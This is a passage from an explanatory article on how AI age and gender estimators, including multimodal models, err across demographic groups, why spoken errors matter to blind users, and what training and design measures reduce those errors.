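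*VLAgeBench* (Sajib, Morol and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.2 Vision, all from 2024. On FG-NET, which has photos of 82 people at different ages, many of them taken in childhood, all three models underestimated age on average. GPT-4o had a mean absolute error of 3.7 years and a mean error of −3.3 years, so nearly all of its error came from underestimates. The mean errors of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.2 Vision were −1.9 and −3.7 years.

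Algorithms from Cyberlink, Daon and Dermalog overestimated the ages of 17-year-olds in NIST's tests. Multimodal models may underestimate young people's ages, but their underestimates on FG-NET could instead come mainly from its photos of adults. Sajib and colleagues mention differences between demographic groups but give no figures for them.

Elobaid (2026), in *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models*, gives more detail by group. The study tested four models on Casual Conversations, in which people state their own age and gender, with up to 120 images from each group. The table gives the share of age estimates within five years of the stated age on the first version of the collection:

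| Age | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemma 3n | Qwen 2.5 Omni | Phi-4 Multimodal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 55% | 74% | 61% | 58% |
| 30–39 | 48% | 64% | 67% | 43% |
| 40–49 | 60% | 38% | 43% | 22% |
| 50–59 | 56% | 53% | 28% | 38% |
| 60–69 | 66% | 46% | 24% | 23% |
| 70 and over | 40% | 32% | 8% | 13% |

All four models did worst on people over 70. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the most even results, and the other three are small models with downloadable weights. Elobaid didn't test a dedicated estimator on these images, so the table can't show whether one would have done better.

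Many of the errors came from models repeating the same age. Qwen 2.5 Omni gave the age 60 for 65% of the people over 70, and Phi-4 did so for 63%. On the second version of Casual Conversations, Gemma 3n answered "20" for 98% of the people aged 18 to 29 and for 51% of those in their thirties. Elobaid counted 97.5% of Gemma 3n's answers for the younger group as correct, but that score is weak evidence that the model can tell ages apart, because it gave nearly everyone in the group the same age.

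For gender, the two versions of the collection produced different gaps:

| Model | Women, version 1 | Men, version 1 | Women, version 2 | Men, version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.8% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 3.3% |
| Gemma 3n | 0.8% | 1.7% | 5.0% | 6.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 Omni | 5.8% | 2.5% | 6.2% | 3.8% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 6.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% | 57.5% |

These are the shares of people each model mislabelled. Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on women in the first version and on men in the second, but it mislabelled only seven women and one man in the first, and two women and four men in the second. The rise in Phi-4's error rate on the second version is much too large to be chance. A developer who had tested Phi-4 only on the first version would have expected about one wrong label in 20.

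The main finding of *Gender Shades* was that classifiers did far worse on darker-skinned women. Elobaid doesn't report gender errors by skin type and sex together, so the results can't show whether these models do the same. The prompts also offered only two genders.

General-purpose models may not show the same gaps in accuracy between groups as dedicated software. The evidence comes from face verification, the task of deciding whether two photos show the same person. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2026) tested nine open models, eight of which gave usable scores. On one of the two benchmarks, five of the eight had their highest error rate for Caucasian faces, whereas dedicated face recognition more often does worst on darker-skinned people. Some of the weakest models looked fair only because they made many errors for every group. Verification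 is a different task from description, so these results don't predict who will get the worst age or gender descriptions.

### Remembering an age instead of estimating it

Multimodal models learn facts about famous people in training and sometimes use them when estimating age from a photo. Imgrund, Hanfeld and colleagues (2026), in *When a Zero-Shooter Cheats*, showed Google's Gemma 3 a photo of the actor Will Smith at 32. It estimated his age as 50, close to his age when its training data ended. The estimate was still 50 after the researchers added heavy noise to the photo, while the same noise changed the estimate for an unknown person from 25 to 60.

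This effect, called the identity shortcut, was measured by comparing six models with MiVOLO, whose training data probably included few celebrities. If a model's age estimates differ from MiVOLO's more for celebrities it can name than for other people, the extra difference probably comes from recognising the celebrities. The extra difference was 1.5 years for Gemini 3 Flash, 1.2 years for Gemma 3 and less than half a year for the other four.

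Most blind users rarely photograph film stars, so mistaken recognition matters more to them than correct recognition. Imgrund and colleagues collected 200 images from a video platform, all newer than the models' training data. They checked whether the numbers inside each model looked more like those for people it could name or for people it couldn't. About 18% of the images produced the pattern for a known person in Qwen 3.5, and about 11% did in Gemma 4. The models may have been matching these strangers to someone famous.

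As a further test, the researchers shifted each model's internal state towards the pattern for unknown people. The MAE, in years, changed as follows:

| Model | AgeDB (celebrities) | AgeDB, shifted | FG-NET (not celebrities) | FG-NET, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 8.5 | 8.0 | 8.4 | 6.2 |
| Gemma 4 | 6.5 | 6.7 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 9.2 | 8.9 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Qwen-VL 2.5 | 8.9 | 7.8 | 9.0 | 7.0 |
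| Qwen 3.5 | 13.5 | 10.7 | 8.8 | 7.2 |

Misidentification of ordinary people is unlikely to explain all of the improvement on FG-NET, which Imgrund and colleagues take as evidence that the models had been making this mistake. For Qwen-VL 2.5, only 0.6% of the FG-NET photos produced the known-person pattern, yet the average error fell by two years. Those few photos would have needed errors of more than 300 years each to account for that drop. Unless the check missed most of the misidentified faces, the shift must also have improved the estimates in some other way.

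The shortcut can also make benchmark results misleading. Several of the collections that Ren and colleagues used consist largely of celebrities, so a model's estimates may depend partly on memory. Estimates that rely on memory change less when a picture gets worse, so a model tested mainly on famous faces can seem better at handling blur and noise than it will be with strangers.

### When the job decides the gender

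A person in a firefighter's helmet, photographed from behind, may show no sign of their gender. Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, used pictures like this to separate the effect of occupation from that of the face. They generated 60 images of faceless or obscured figures for each of 15 occupations, and a human annotator removed any with visible signs of gender.

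They then gave four models two prompts. The first was "Describe what this person is doing." Qwen2-VL, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL2.5 nearly always answered in neutral terms, such as "the person is arranging flowers". The second asked the models to guess whether the person was male or female, in one word. The table gives the share of these guesses that were "male", next to the share of women in each occupation in the United States:

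| Occupation | Women in the occupation | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA 1.6 | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Pilot | 7% | 63% | 58% | 88% | 88% |
| Scientist | 49% | 88% | 88% | 98% | 98% |
| Nurse | 87% | 33% | 35% | 58% | 47% |
| Hairdresser | 92% | 88% | 88% | 97% | 92% |
| Babysitter | 93% | 72% | 72% | 97% | 83% |
| Preschool teacher | 97% | 40% | 47% | 73% | 53% |

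The occupation clearly affects the guess, since Qwen2-VL labelled every firefighter male but only a third of the nurses. But the models don't simply reproduce employment statistics, or they would have labelled most hairdressers female. Suppose the pictures contain no clue to gender and 92% of the hairdressers a user meets are women. Qwen2-VL's guess would then be wrong with a probability of

0.88 × 0.92 + 0.12 × 0.08 = 0.82

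For firefighters it would be wrong only 5% of the time, but those errors would include every woman.

When Qwen2-VL generated its reasons before guessing, they included that flower shops are "typically associated with women" and that a florist can be of any gender, and its final answer was "male".

The pictures themselves may be a weakness. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash generated them, and an image generator may give a faceless figure a man's build more often than a woman's. A single annotator may not have noticed every difference in shoulders or posture. Male-looking figures could explain part of the general lean towards "male", but are less likely to explain why hairdressers and nurses got such different results.

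The researchers also compared the models' internal numbers for each patch of an image with those for words like "man" and "mother". For babysitters, the internal association was often female, but the models answered "male". On average, female associations were strongest in the middle to later layers and weakened before the answer, while male ones kept growing. Changing the clothes from blue to pink substantially weakened the male association.

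These pictures are deliberately difficult, and the same study found that models report gender accurately when it is clearly visible. However, a blind user may well photograph someone from behind or in protective clothing, and "Is it a man or a woman?" is a natural follow-up question that pushes the model to guess.

*Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined where occupational gender bias arises inside models when they answer questions about real photographs, such as "Is there a female doctor in the photo?" It replaced parts of the models' internal activity and measured how the bias changed. In LLaVA-1.5, deeper language layers contributed more to the bias, while the contribution of the vision layers stayed flat at around 30%. In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, the vision layers contributed 44 to 48%. A sharper picture probably wouldn't remove the bias, since much of it arises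 in the language layers.

### Wording, refusals and hedges

Smaller changes in wording than the one from "describe" to "guess" in the faceless pictures can also alter an answer. In *Ask Me Again Differently*, Malik, Abdullah and colleagues (2025) asked five models about the personality of people in 5,010 face images, wording each question in five ways, such as "Does the person look [trait]?" and "Can this person be described as [trait]?" The probability of a "yes" from the same model differed significantly between wordings.

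The answers also varied by group. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave men a higher-than-average probability of "yes" for 62% of the negative traits, and did the same for women for 6%. A face doesn't show whether someone is honest, so a user who asks whether a stranger seems trustworthy may get an answer based on little more than a stereotype.

The study's overall bias score is less informative. It counts a trait as biased if any of the five wordings gives a statistically significant difference between groups, and all five models scored between 98 and 100 out of 100. Five independent tests at the usual 5% level would flag about 23% of traits by chance, and with thousands of images even a trivial difference can be significant. The study's questions didn't cover age or gender, so its results can't show how much the wording would change those descriptions.

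Some errors persist however the prompt is worded. Imgrund and colleagues told models to ignore who the person was or to focus on visible features, but neither instruction had a significant effect on the identity shortcut.

The age tests show little about refusals because the prompts discouraged them. Sajib and colleagues told the models to return their "best guess" if they couldn't estimate an age. Elobaid's prompts required an answer in a fixed format, and none of the four models refused or gave an invalid answer for any image. They did so only for voice recordings. On one set of recordings, Phi-4 gave no valid age for 38 to 44% of speakers, depending on age group.

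When models can answer freely, they use gender-neutral wording more for some people than for others. Asked what the faceless figures were doing, LLaVA 1.6 used neutral wording for every chef and 92% of the nurses, but for only 20% of the delivery drivers. It called the other drivers male. Be My AI described a short-haired woman as "a person", which suggests that neutral wording may also depend on how conventional someone's appearance is, though one case can't establish a pattern.

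A model can look more accurate than it is for some groups if it hedges more often about them. Suppose a model names the gender of 95 out of 100 long-haired women and only 60 out of 100 short-haired women, and gets one wrong in each group. When it names a gender, its error rate is below 2% for both groups, yet a user would hear "a person" for 40 of the short-haired women and five of the long-haired women. Testers would have to report how often the model declines to answer for each group, as well as how often it is wrong. They would also need to know which refusals come from the model and which from the maker's rules, such as the face-blurring in Be My AI's 2023 trial.

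## Why does a mistake matter more when it is spoken?

A sighted person who sees the caption "a man in his fifties" under a photo of a 38-year-old woman notices the mistake and ignores it. A blind user who hears those words about a woman at the next table can't compare them with her face, and may act on them. If the phone plays them through its loudspeaker, the woman hears them too. An earphone or a braille display would spare her the embarrassment, but the user would still be misinformed.

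### What the user does next

The first harm comes from what the user does with the wrong information. Someone who hears a woman described as "a man" may greet her with "Excuse me, sir". Someone who hears a lost 14-year-old girl described as "a woman in her twenties" may not realise that she needs an adult's help.

For *Shared Privacy Concerns of the Visually Impaired and Sighted Bystanders*, Akter, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) ran two online surveys in the United States about automated descriptions of people. In one, 128 people with visual impairments imagined wearing smart glasses at a social gathering. In the other, 136 sighted people imagined that someone else's glasses were describing them. Both groups rated how comfortable they would be with eleven kinds of information, including age, gender, weight and whether someone was looking at the wearer, and explained their ratings.

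Twenty-four of the visually impaired participants raised concerns about accuracy, especially about embarrassing themselves by acting on a mistake. One 21-year-old reported that AI tools had put their age anywhere from 16 to 45. This participant imagined being told that someone was a 25-year-old man, acting on it, and then learning that the person was a 32-year-old woman. Another thought it would be humiliating to use the wrong pronoun for someone because the software had guessed their gender.

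The 24 are 19% of the participants, but the share of users who worry about errors could be higher or lower. The survey didn't ask about accuracy directly, so some people who worried about it may not have mentioned it. But the description of the glasses mentioned accuracy, which may have prompted some of the answers. Only 30 of the 128 used assistive technology to find out about other people, so the survey is better evidence of what users fear than of what has happened to them.

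### Does the user notice?

An error does less harm if the user catches it at once. Hong and Kacorri (2024), in *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, measured how often users caught the errors of a phone app that identifies groceries. They gave the app to 12 blind or low-vision people. It could recognise 15 products, such as diced tomatoes, oregano and Diet Coke. Each participant photographed every product twice at home, listened to the app's answer and judged whether it was right. If the app answered "Don't know", they took another photo.

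The app was right 76% of the time. The table gives the average number of trials per participant (the published averages add up to 29.5, not 30):

| Participant's judgement | App was right | App was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "The app is right" | 21.8 | 3.7 |
| "The app is wrong" | 0.8 | 3.2 |

Nearly one in four of the app's answers was wrong. Participants caught about half of these errors, so about one in seven of the answers they accepted was wrong.

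Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether an answer was correct. They were certain or very certain in 90% of the trials in which they rightly accepted an answer, and in 84% of those in which they accepted a wrong one. They also didn't get better at catching errors with practice. They caught 51% in the first round and 46% in the second, a difference that could easily be chance, although they decided faster in the second. Even so, eight of the 12 participants disagreed that errors were hard to identify.

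These figures can't be applied directly to descriptions of people. In some ways the task was easier, because participants could shake a can or feel a packet, knew all 15 possible answers and were looking for mistakes. In other ways it was harder, because some of the products felt nearly identical and there was no voice to provide clues, as there may be with a stranger. The average is also uncertain, because there were only 12 participants and they differed widely in how many errors they caught.

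### Explaining a mistake away

People may miss errors because they find a way to make a wrong description fit. MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues observed this in six blind Twitter users in *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images* (2017). They gave the users 14 posts with captions written by Microsoft's software, including four captions that were completely wrong, and warned them that some captions would contain errors.

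In one post, Hillary Clinton wrote about proving wrong those who believe that "our best days are behind us". The photo showed her walking onto a stage, but the caption, which opened with a statement of low confidence, described a man doing a skateboard trick at night. One participant concluded that the man must be an older skateboarder, which would fit the text of the post. She had earlier said that she trusted the captions only 50% and always checked a photo with her daughter before sharing it, but she admitted that she would probably have shared this one.

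A listener could do the same with a person. Someone who hears the description "a man" and then a high voice may conclude that the man has a high voice. MacLeod and colleagues didn't test this, but their participants made larger adjustments than this to keep a caption believable.

The researchers then tested whether wording could make people more sceptical. In an online experiment, 100 people with visual impairments rated ten captioned posts. Some heard how likely each caption was to be right ("There's an 80% chance that's a cat"), and others how likely it was to be wrong ("There's a 20% chance I'm wrong, but I think that's a cat"). The researchers also compared percentages with ordinary words.

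The captions that fitted the post badly were all at least partly wrong. The wording that stressed error lowered average trust in them from 2.0 to 1.8 on a three-point scale, and their rated helpfulness for understanding the image from 3.8 to 3.4 out of 5. For captions that fitted well, trust didn't change and helpfulness rose slightly. Percentages worked about as well as words.

The effect is small, and the evidence for it is weaker than the reported significance suggests. The statistical test seems to have treated each participant's four ratings as coming from four different people. The wordings also differed in strength. At the lowest confidence level, one group heard "I'm only sort of confident" and the other heard "I have absolutely no idea". Some of the drop in trust may come from the blunter phrase rather than from the framing.

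Hedging also works only if the software's confidence is low when it is wrong. One caption described an alligator on a golf course as a horse, with 98% confidence.

### What a user can check

In *Misfitting With AI* (2024), Alharbi, Lor and colleagues interviewed 26 people, 25 of them totally blind, about how they verify such apps' descriptions. The participants used the apps daily or weekly and had developed several methods, most of which work better on objects than on strangers.

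Many users easily correct errors in printed text that is read aloud. One participant often hears "dot corn" and knows that the web address ends in "dot com", because "dot corn" makes no sense. The description "a man in his forties" makes sense whether or not the person is a man, so users have no reason to doubt it from the wording alone.

A user can check an app's description of an object by touch, but not its description of a passer-by. For example, when an app described a packet as possibly an ice pop, the packet's owner could feel that it held corn on the cob.

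Some participants learn an app's limits by trying it where they already know the answer. One used Be My AI in a familiar bar and noticed it naming brands that the bar didn't sell. A user can also test a description app on friends, but if those friends are all young and White, good results are weak evidence of how the app will describe other people.

A second app can provide another opinion, but it may not settle the question. When Seeing AI and TapTapSee identified the same object as a clock and a hat, the participant never found out what it was. Agreement can also mislead, because apps can be weak on the same groups of people. All three services in *Gender Shades* did worst on darker-skinned women. If two apps each got 3% of genders wrong and their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong about the same person only about once in 1,100 people. When both describe a darker-skinned woman as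 a man, their agreement is much weaker evidence than that figure suggests.

The remaining method is to ask a sighted person. One teacher asked colleagues whether the staff room really had the vending machine that Be My AI had described. It is harder to ask "Is that a man or a woman?" when the person can hear, and a user with a sighted companion has little need for the app to answer that question.

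Users can also challenge the app, but its reply may not show whether the description was right. One participant sent Be My AI a photo of themselves on a nature trail, and it described their white cane as a hiking pole. The participant asked whether it was a hiking pole or a white cane, and the app repeated its mistake. Another participant pointed out a wrong phone number, and the app apologized. An apology doesn't confirm the error, since a model may also apologize to a user who is mistaken.

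### Within earshot

The person being described knows the right answer but can supply it only if they hear the description. Several of the sighted people Akter and colleagues surveyed dreaded hearing it. One would be embarrassed by an age guess that was too high. Another worried that the glasses would report a weight of 400 pounds instead of 200. A transgender participant expected the glasses to get their gender wrong at some point, giving people "more reasons to misgender me".

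One man objected to the glasses "announcing" his weight at a party. The survey's description of the glasses included an earphone, so only the wearer would have heard it. He may have missed that detail, or he may have pictured the technology as people often encounter it, on a phone with the sound turned up.

An earphone prevents this embarrassment, but it also keeps the described person from correcting the error. A woman who hears a loudspeaker describe her as "a man in his fifties" can tell the user that the description is wrong. If the user hears it privately and calls her "sir", she may never learn that the device caused the mistake.

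Correcting a mistake can be risky for a transgender person. If a trans man's colleagues don't know that he is trans, and a phone announces "a woman" when he walks into a meeting, he can either let the error stand or object and draw attention to his gender. According to Akter and colleagues' summary, interviews by Hamidi and colleagues suggest that a machine's mistake may also hurt more than a person's.

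Older people probably have the most reason to complain about age errors, since the software gets their ages most wrong. But the survey contains little from them. Akter and colleagues recruited the sighted group through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and only 11 of the 136 were 50 or over.

### When the user is the person in the picture

Some blind people use description apps to check their own appearance. In *'AI mirrors' changing the way blind people see themselves* (The Financial Express, 2026, reprinted from the BBC), a writer who has always been completely blind says that after a 20-minute skincare routine, she sends photos of herself to Be My Eyes and asks how her skin looks. *Pitfalls in Assistive Models for the Blind* identifies her as the freelance journalist Milagros Costabel.

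Such users can catch errors about age and gender because they know their own. The 21-year-old in Akter and colleagues' survey could dismiss an estimate of 45. Errors about appearance are harder to dismiss. TechRepublic's *How AI Mirrors Are Changing the Way Blind People See Themselves* (2026) describes Joaquín Valentinuzzi, who used AI to choose photos for a dating app. The AI sometimes got his hair colour wrong, and it described his expression as neutral when he was smiling.

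According to TechRepublic, such errors can make people insecure, particularly when others encourage them to rely on these tools to learn about their bodies. It also warns that AI systems reflect narrow, Western standards of beauty. The evidence is a few personal accounts, and TechRepublic notes that there is little research on the emotional effects. In one positive account, the blind content creator Lucy Edwards was delighted that AI could describe how she looked beside her husband on their wedding day.

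### Losing trust in the tool

A user who discovers a serious error may stop using the tool for that purpose. SmarterArticles' *When Help Makes Things Up* (2026) quotes a participant in an American Foundation for the Blind survey who had asked an AI tool how to use a medicine. The tool gave instructions for chewing tablets, but the medicine came in a tube and was meant for the skin. The participant decided to stop using AI for such tasks and to always confirm with a human.

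Losing trust was a sensible reaction, but it does harm when users also stop trusting the tool for tasks it does well, or when they have to arrange sighted help for something it could have handled.

The opposite mistake is probably more common with descriptions of strangers. Users lose trust over the errors they discover, so a tool whose errors stay hidden can seem better than it is. Suppose an app gets 3% of genders wrong and a user discovers one in three of those errors. The error rate will appear to be 1%. An app with an error rate of 1.5% whose users discover every error would seem worse, although it makes half as many errors.

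Hong and Kacorri's interviews show how this could happen. They asked participants about each description or recognition app that the participant used regularly, which gave 20 person-app pairs. In nine pairs, the participant never checked the app's output, and in six, the participant reported never having encountered an error.

### How small error rates add up

A single wrong description may be trivial, but a person who uses such a system all day will hear many descriptions. If an app is right about gender with probability *a*, and its errors are independent of one another, the chance of at least one error in *n* descriptions is

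P(at least one error) = 1 − *a*ⁿ

If a system identifies gender with 97% accuracy and a user hears 20 descriptions a day, the chance of hearing at least one wrong gender that day is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or 46%. The user will hear about 18 wrong genders in a month.

| Accuracy | At least one error in a day | Expected errors in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 18% | 6 |
| 97% | 46% | 18 |
| 95.8% (OpenVINO's figure for its small network) | 58% | 25 |
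| 90% | 88% | 60 |

Twenty descriptions a day is a lot for someone who occasionally takes a photo, but it would be few for someone wearing glasses with a continuous commentary like ScribeMe's.

Age errors are much more frequent. The median algorithm NIST tested would put about three in ten young men in the wrong decade. A user who heard the ages of 20 young men a day would hear about six in the wrong decade, and would have a day without such an error only about once every three and a half years.

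In practice, errors aren't independent, since software can mislabel the same person in every photo, as Microsoft's service did with some of the women in Qiu and colleagues' test. In the extreme case, an app always gets a given person's gender right or always gets it wrong. If each user hears 20 descriptions a day of a single colleague, 97% of users never hear an error and 3% hear 20 a day. The average is still 0.6 errors per user per day, the same as with independent errors, but all of them affect the same few users and their colleagues.

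### The same app, a worse tool

A user's own error rate depends on whom they meet. If *s* is the share of a group among the people an app describes to the user, and *e* is the app's error rate for that group, then

user's error rate = Σ *s* × *e*

where the sum runs over all groups. Two people with the same phone and the same app can therefore get tools of very different quality.

Consider two blind users who each hear descriptions of ten women and ten men a day. Everyone the first user meets is White, and everyone the second meets is African American. The table applies the error rates that Qiu and colleagues measured on mugshots, assuming independent errors:

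| Service | First user: at least one wrong gender a day | First user: errors in 100 days | Second user: at least one wrong gender a day | Second user: errors in 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 11% | 12 | 37% | 45 |
| Amazon | 23% | 26 | 60% | 90 |

The second user hears the wrong gender more than three times as often with either service. The user's own ethnicity makes no difference here, so a White user in a mostly Black neighbourhood would also hear more errors. These older error rates illustrate the mechanism and don't measure any current app.

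Other uneven error rates also affect some users more than others. With most age estimators, a user in a retirement home would hear the wrong decade for someone's age more often than a user at a university. A user whose friends are mostly non-binary would almost never hear a correct gender from a two-category classifier.

An average error rate hides these differences between users. A developer who treats an error gap only as a matter of fairness to the people described also misses them. The gap harms the second user too, who has to check more often or makes more mistakes with friends and neighbours.

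Alharbi and colleagues' participants had already run into the same inequality with things other than faces. One couldn't get an app to identify products from the Mexican shop next door. Another had a T-shirt showing an Apsara, a female figure from Cambodian dance, and Seeing AI described the figure as an animal. Apps also failed to read Korean and Khmer text. These general-purpose apps worked less well on the things in the participants' own homes and neighbourhoods.

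### Don't sighted people misjudge strangers too?

Sighted people also call women "sir" and guess ages badly, and some of Hamidi and colleagues' participants reported that people misgender certain non-binary people every time. One of Akter and colleagues' sighted participants said that people often thought he or she was angry or sad, and asked why AI should do any better. An app that makes as many mistakes as a sighted passer-by may leave a blind user no worse off than a sighted person.

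That is a fair standard, but it is hard to apply because none of the studies discussed here compared how sighted people and a description app judge the same strangers in the street. Sighted people may well make larger age errors than the best software. But they can keep looking and usually know when they are unsure, which helps them use their estimates.

A sighted companion who describes someone aloud can make the same mistakes as an app. But Alharbi and colleagues' participants valued human descriptions partly because they could question them. If asked "Are you sure?", a companion can look again and admit to having guessed. Users can't question a dedicated pipeline this way. They can question a multimodal model, but its second answer doesn't reliably show how uncertain the first one was.

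A blind user has other evidence that can expose spoken errors, which is a reason to worry less about them. If the person described speaks, their voice often reveals a mistake about gender and sometimes a large one about age. A reply, or the lack of one, soon shows whether "facing you" meant that the person was listening.

How far a voice should change the user's mind depends on how reliable the app is for that particular person. Suppose a user meets equal numbers of men and women and hears "a man" from an app that is right 97% of the time for both. The odds that the person is a man are 97 to 3, or about 32 to 1. The person then speaks, in a voice that is 20 times as common among women as among men. If the errors of voice and camera are unrelated, the new odds are

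32 / 20 = 1.6 to 1 in favour of "man"

A user who trusts the 97% figure should still lean slightly towards "man". But the app might perform like Face++'s service in 2017, whose "male" labels were wrong nearly one time in four for darker-skinned people. If so, and if the person has darker skin, the odds start at about 3 to 1 in favour of "man", and hearing the same voice shifts them to nearly 7 to 1 in favour of "woman". The user can't see the person's skin and probably doesn't know the error rates, so they can't tell which calculation applies.

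Voices can mislead too. People on the phone sometimes misgender trans people whom strangers usually gender correctly in person, so a user who trusted the voice over a correct label could introduce an error.

The person's voice also often comes too late to help. A user may want the description to decide whether to speak to someone, and the user's first word may be "sir". Someone across the room, asleep on a train or in a photograph may never speak. In these cases the user has little to go on except the app's description, whereas a sighted person could look.

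Software also repeats its mistakes more consistently than a crowd does. Suppose three in ten strangers misgender a trans man. The other seven still get it right, but if a popular app labels him "a woman" in every photo, all of its users hear the same mistake.

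## How can the errors be reduced, or the doubt be voiced?

Retraining on suitable faces has produced some of the largest measured improvements in age and gender estimates. Even the best estimators make mistakes, so an app also needs to tell its user how uncertain each estimate is. Most methods of conveying this uncertainty work worst for the groups with the largest errors.

### Training on different faces

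An estimator does best on people and cameras like those in its training data. Athar, Koner and colleagues (2026), in *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems*, demonstrated this with SwinAge, which checks faces against the ages people declare to Aadhaar, India's national identity system. They started from an existing network with a mean absolute error of 7.0 years on Aadhaar photos. Retraining its age-estimation layers on 1.45 million of these photos cut the error to 2.9 years.

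This accuracy depends on tuning the model to one population. A version trained on Aadhaar photos and six public collections together had an error of 3.5 years on Aadhaar photos. The developer of a description app can't tune it this closely, because it has to work for everyone its users meet.

Equal numbers don't guarantee equal errors either. Men and women were almost equally common in SwinAge's test set, and presumably in its training set, but the mean absolute error was 3.1 years for women and 2.8 for men.

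For gender, Bahiru, Sinshaw and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms*, built BalancedFace from FairFace, UTKFace and other collections. They aimed for similar shares of 189 combinations of age, race and gender, then trained the same network on each of three collections. The table gives the share of each group that the network mislabelled:

| Group | Trained on UTKFace | Trained on FairFace | Trained on BalancedFace |
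|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 45.0% | 35.0% | 27.9% |
| Black men | 7.5% | 24.2% | 26.5% |
| White women | 17.0% | 20.8% | 21.5% |
| White men | 19.9% | 25.3% | 24.0% |
| East Asian women | 11.8% | 15.5% | 19.0% |
| East Asian men | 29.9% | 31.8% | 25.9% |

Compared with FairFace, BalancedFace cut the error rate by 7 percentage points for Black women and 6 for East Asian men. It also cut the rate slightly for White men, but raised it by 3.5 points for East Asian women, 2 for Black men and less than 1 for White women.

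Compared with UTKFace, BalancedFace mostly moved errors from one group to another. Error rates fell sharply for Black women and rose just as noticeably for Black men, while the average of the two went from 26% to 27%. Some of these differences may also come from the test photos, because the researchers split each collection into its own training and test sets.

### Making rare faces count for more

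A developer who can't collect more faces can reweight the existing ones, so that an error on a rare kind of face counts more during training. The simplest weight is one divided by the number of training faces of the same age. This ignores that photos of 71-year-olds also help a network learn what 72-year-olds look like. *Delving into Deep Imbalanced Regression* (2021) introduced a smoothed count that includes neighbouring ages. *Balanced MSE for Imbalanced Visual Regression* (2022) used a different correction for unbalanced ages and reported substantially better estimates for people under 20 and over 70.

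Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Homoscedasticity*, also give more weight to faces the network is unsure about. For each face, training minimises

(1 + *w* × σ) × (true age − estimated age)² / 2

where *w* is larger for rarer ages and σ is the network's own estimate of its likely error. On AgeDB, a collection of celebrity photos, their full method cut the MAE for ages with fewer than 20 training images from 13.4 to 9.9 years. For ages with more than 100 images, the MAE rose from 6.7 to 7.0 years.

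Whether this trade-off lowers a user's average error depends on whom they meet. Ignoring the ages in between, the average error falls only if more than about 6% of those people are of a rare age. A user in a retirement home would benefit, but a user at a university might hear slightly worse estimates overall.

Such gains can also depend on chance. In *Exposing Blind Spots in Deep Imbalanced Regression Evaluation*, Puetz, Brandt and colleagues (2026) trained six methods of this kind repeatedly from different random starting points. Results varied from run to run, especially for rare values. The study used sensor data such as heart rates, not faces, but a developer would be wise to repeat the training before claiming an improvement for 80-year-olds.

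### Penalising the gap itself

Training can also target the difference between groups directly. Bahiru and colleagues describe one version, which adds a penalty to the usual measure of error:

total loss = classification loss + λ × (highest group accuracy − lowest group accuracy)

The developer chooses λ, which sets how much a gap costs. (Their full formula has another term, and the networks in the table above used ordinary training without either.)

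The penalty shrinks if the worse-served group improves, but also if the better-served group gets worse. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls the second outcome "levelling down" and says it is common because bringing the groups together in the middle usually lowers overall accuracy less than raising the worse-served group to the level of the other. Levelling down isn't inevitable, but a developer who reports only the size of the gap can't tell whether it has happened.

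*Jointly De-biasing Face Recognition and Demographic Attribute Estimation* (Gong, Liu and Jain, 2019) presents DebFace, a network that produces separate sets of numbers for a face's gender, age, race and identity. During training, the network adjusts the age numbers until a classifier can predict gender from them no better than chance. The aim is an age estimate that depends less on gender or race.

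Gong and colleagues measured bias as the standard deviation of accuracy across groups. DebFace reduced it from 12.4 to 10.2 for gender and from 10.8 to 7.6 for age, so most of the inequality remained. In face verification, DebFace did better on groups with few images and worse on groups with many. Gong and colleagues don't describe such a loss for age or gender, but accuracy could have fallen for some groups even as the standard deviation shrank.

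Microsoft's results after *Gender Shades* showed that much larger improvements are possible. In gaze estimation, Akgül and colleagues got no reliable benefit from oversampling, resampling or reweighting.

### Getting a better picture

Some errors come from how the software prepares the face. Rotating and scaling each face into a standard position reduced SwinAge's mean absolute error from 3.8 years to 2.9. This step also distorts faces seen from the side, so it may help least with people who aren't facing the camera.

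An app can also check the picture before estimating anything. It can measure the distance between the eyes in pixels, the sharpness, the brightness and the yaw, then display "too dark" or "move closer" and wait for another picture. The difference in error between NIST's border photographs and office portraits suggests that a better picture could lower the MAE by roughly a year for people over 50.

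Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) note in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* that many blind users already check a description by photographing things again from another angle. This is harder with a stranger than with an object. The person may walk away or object, and the user may not want to keep pointing a phone at them.

The check should report a specific fault rather than an overall quality score, which can be lower for some ethnic groups even in good light. It should also limit the number of attempts. Otherwise, a user could spend a minute retrying when the software will never accept their face.

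### Averaging over video frames

An app that films for a second can average its estimates over 30 frames. Suppose the software has a lasting error of *b* years for a certain person, plus a momentary error with a standard deviation of *s* years that changes from frame to frame. With *n* independent frames, the typical error of the average is

√(*b*² + *s*²/*n*)

If the lasting error *b* is 5 years and the momentary error *s* is 3 years, the typical error is 5.8 years with one frame and 5.0 years with 30. Averaging the frames removes nearly all of the momentary error but none of the lasting error. The real gain would be smaller, because neighbouring frames share the same light, angle and expression.

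Averaging gender scores across frames helps with a face that scores 0.45 in one frame and 0.60 in the next, but not with the 30 women whom Microsoft's service mislabelled in every photo of them that Qiu and colleagues tested.

### Correcting the numbers afterwards

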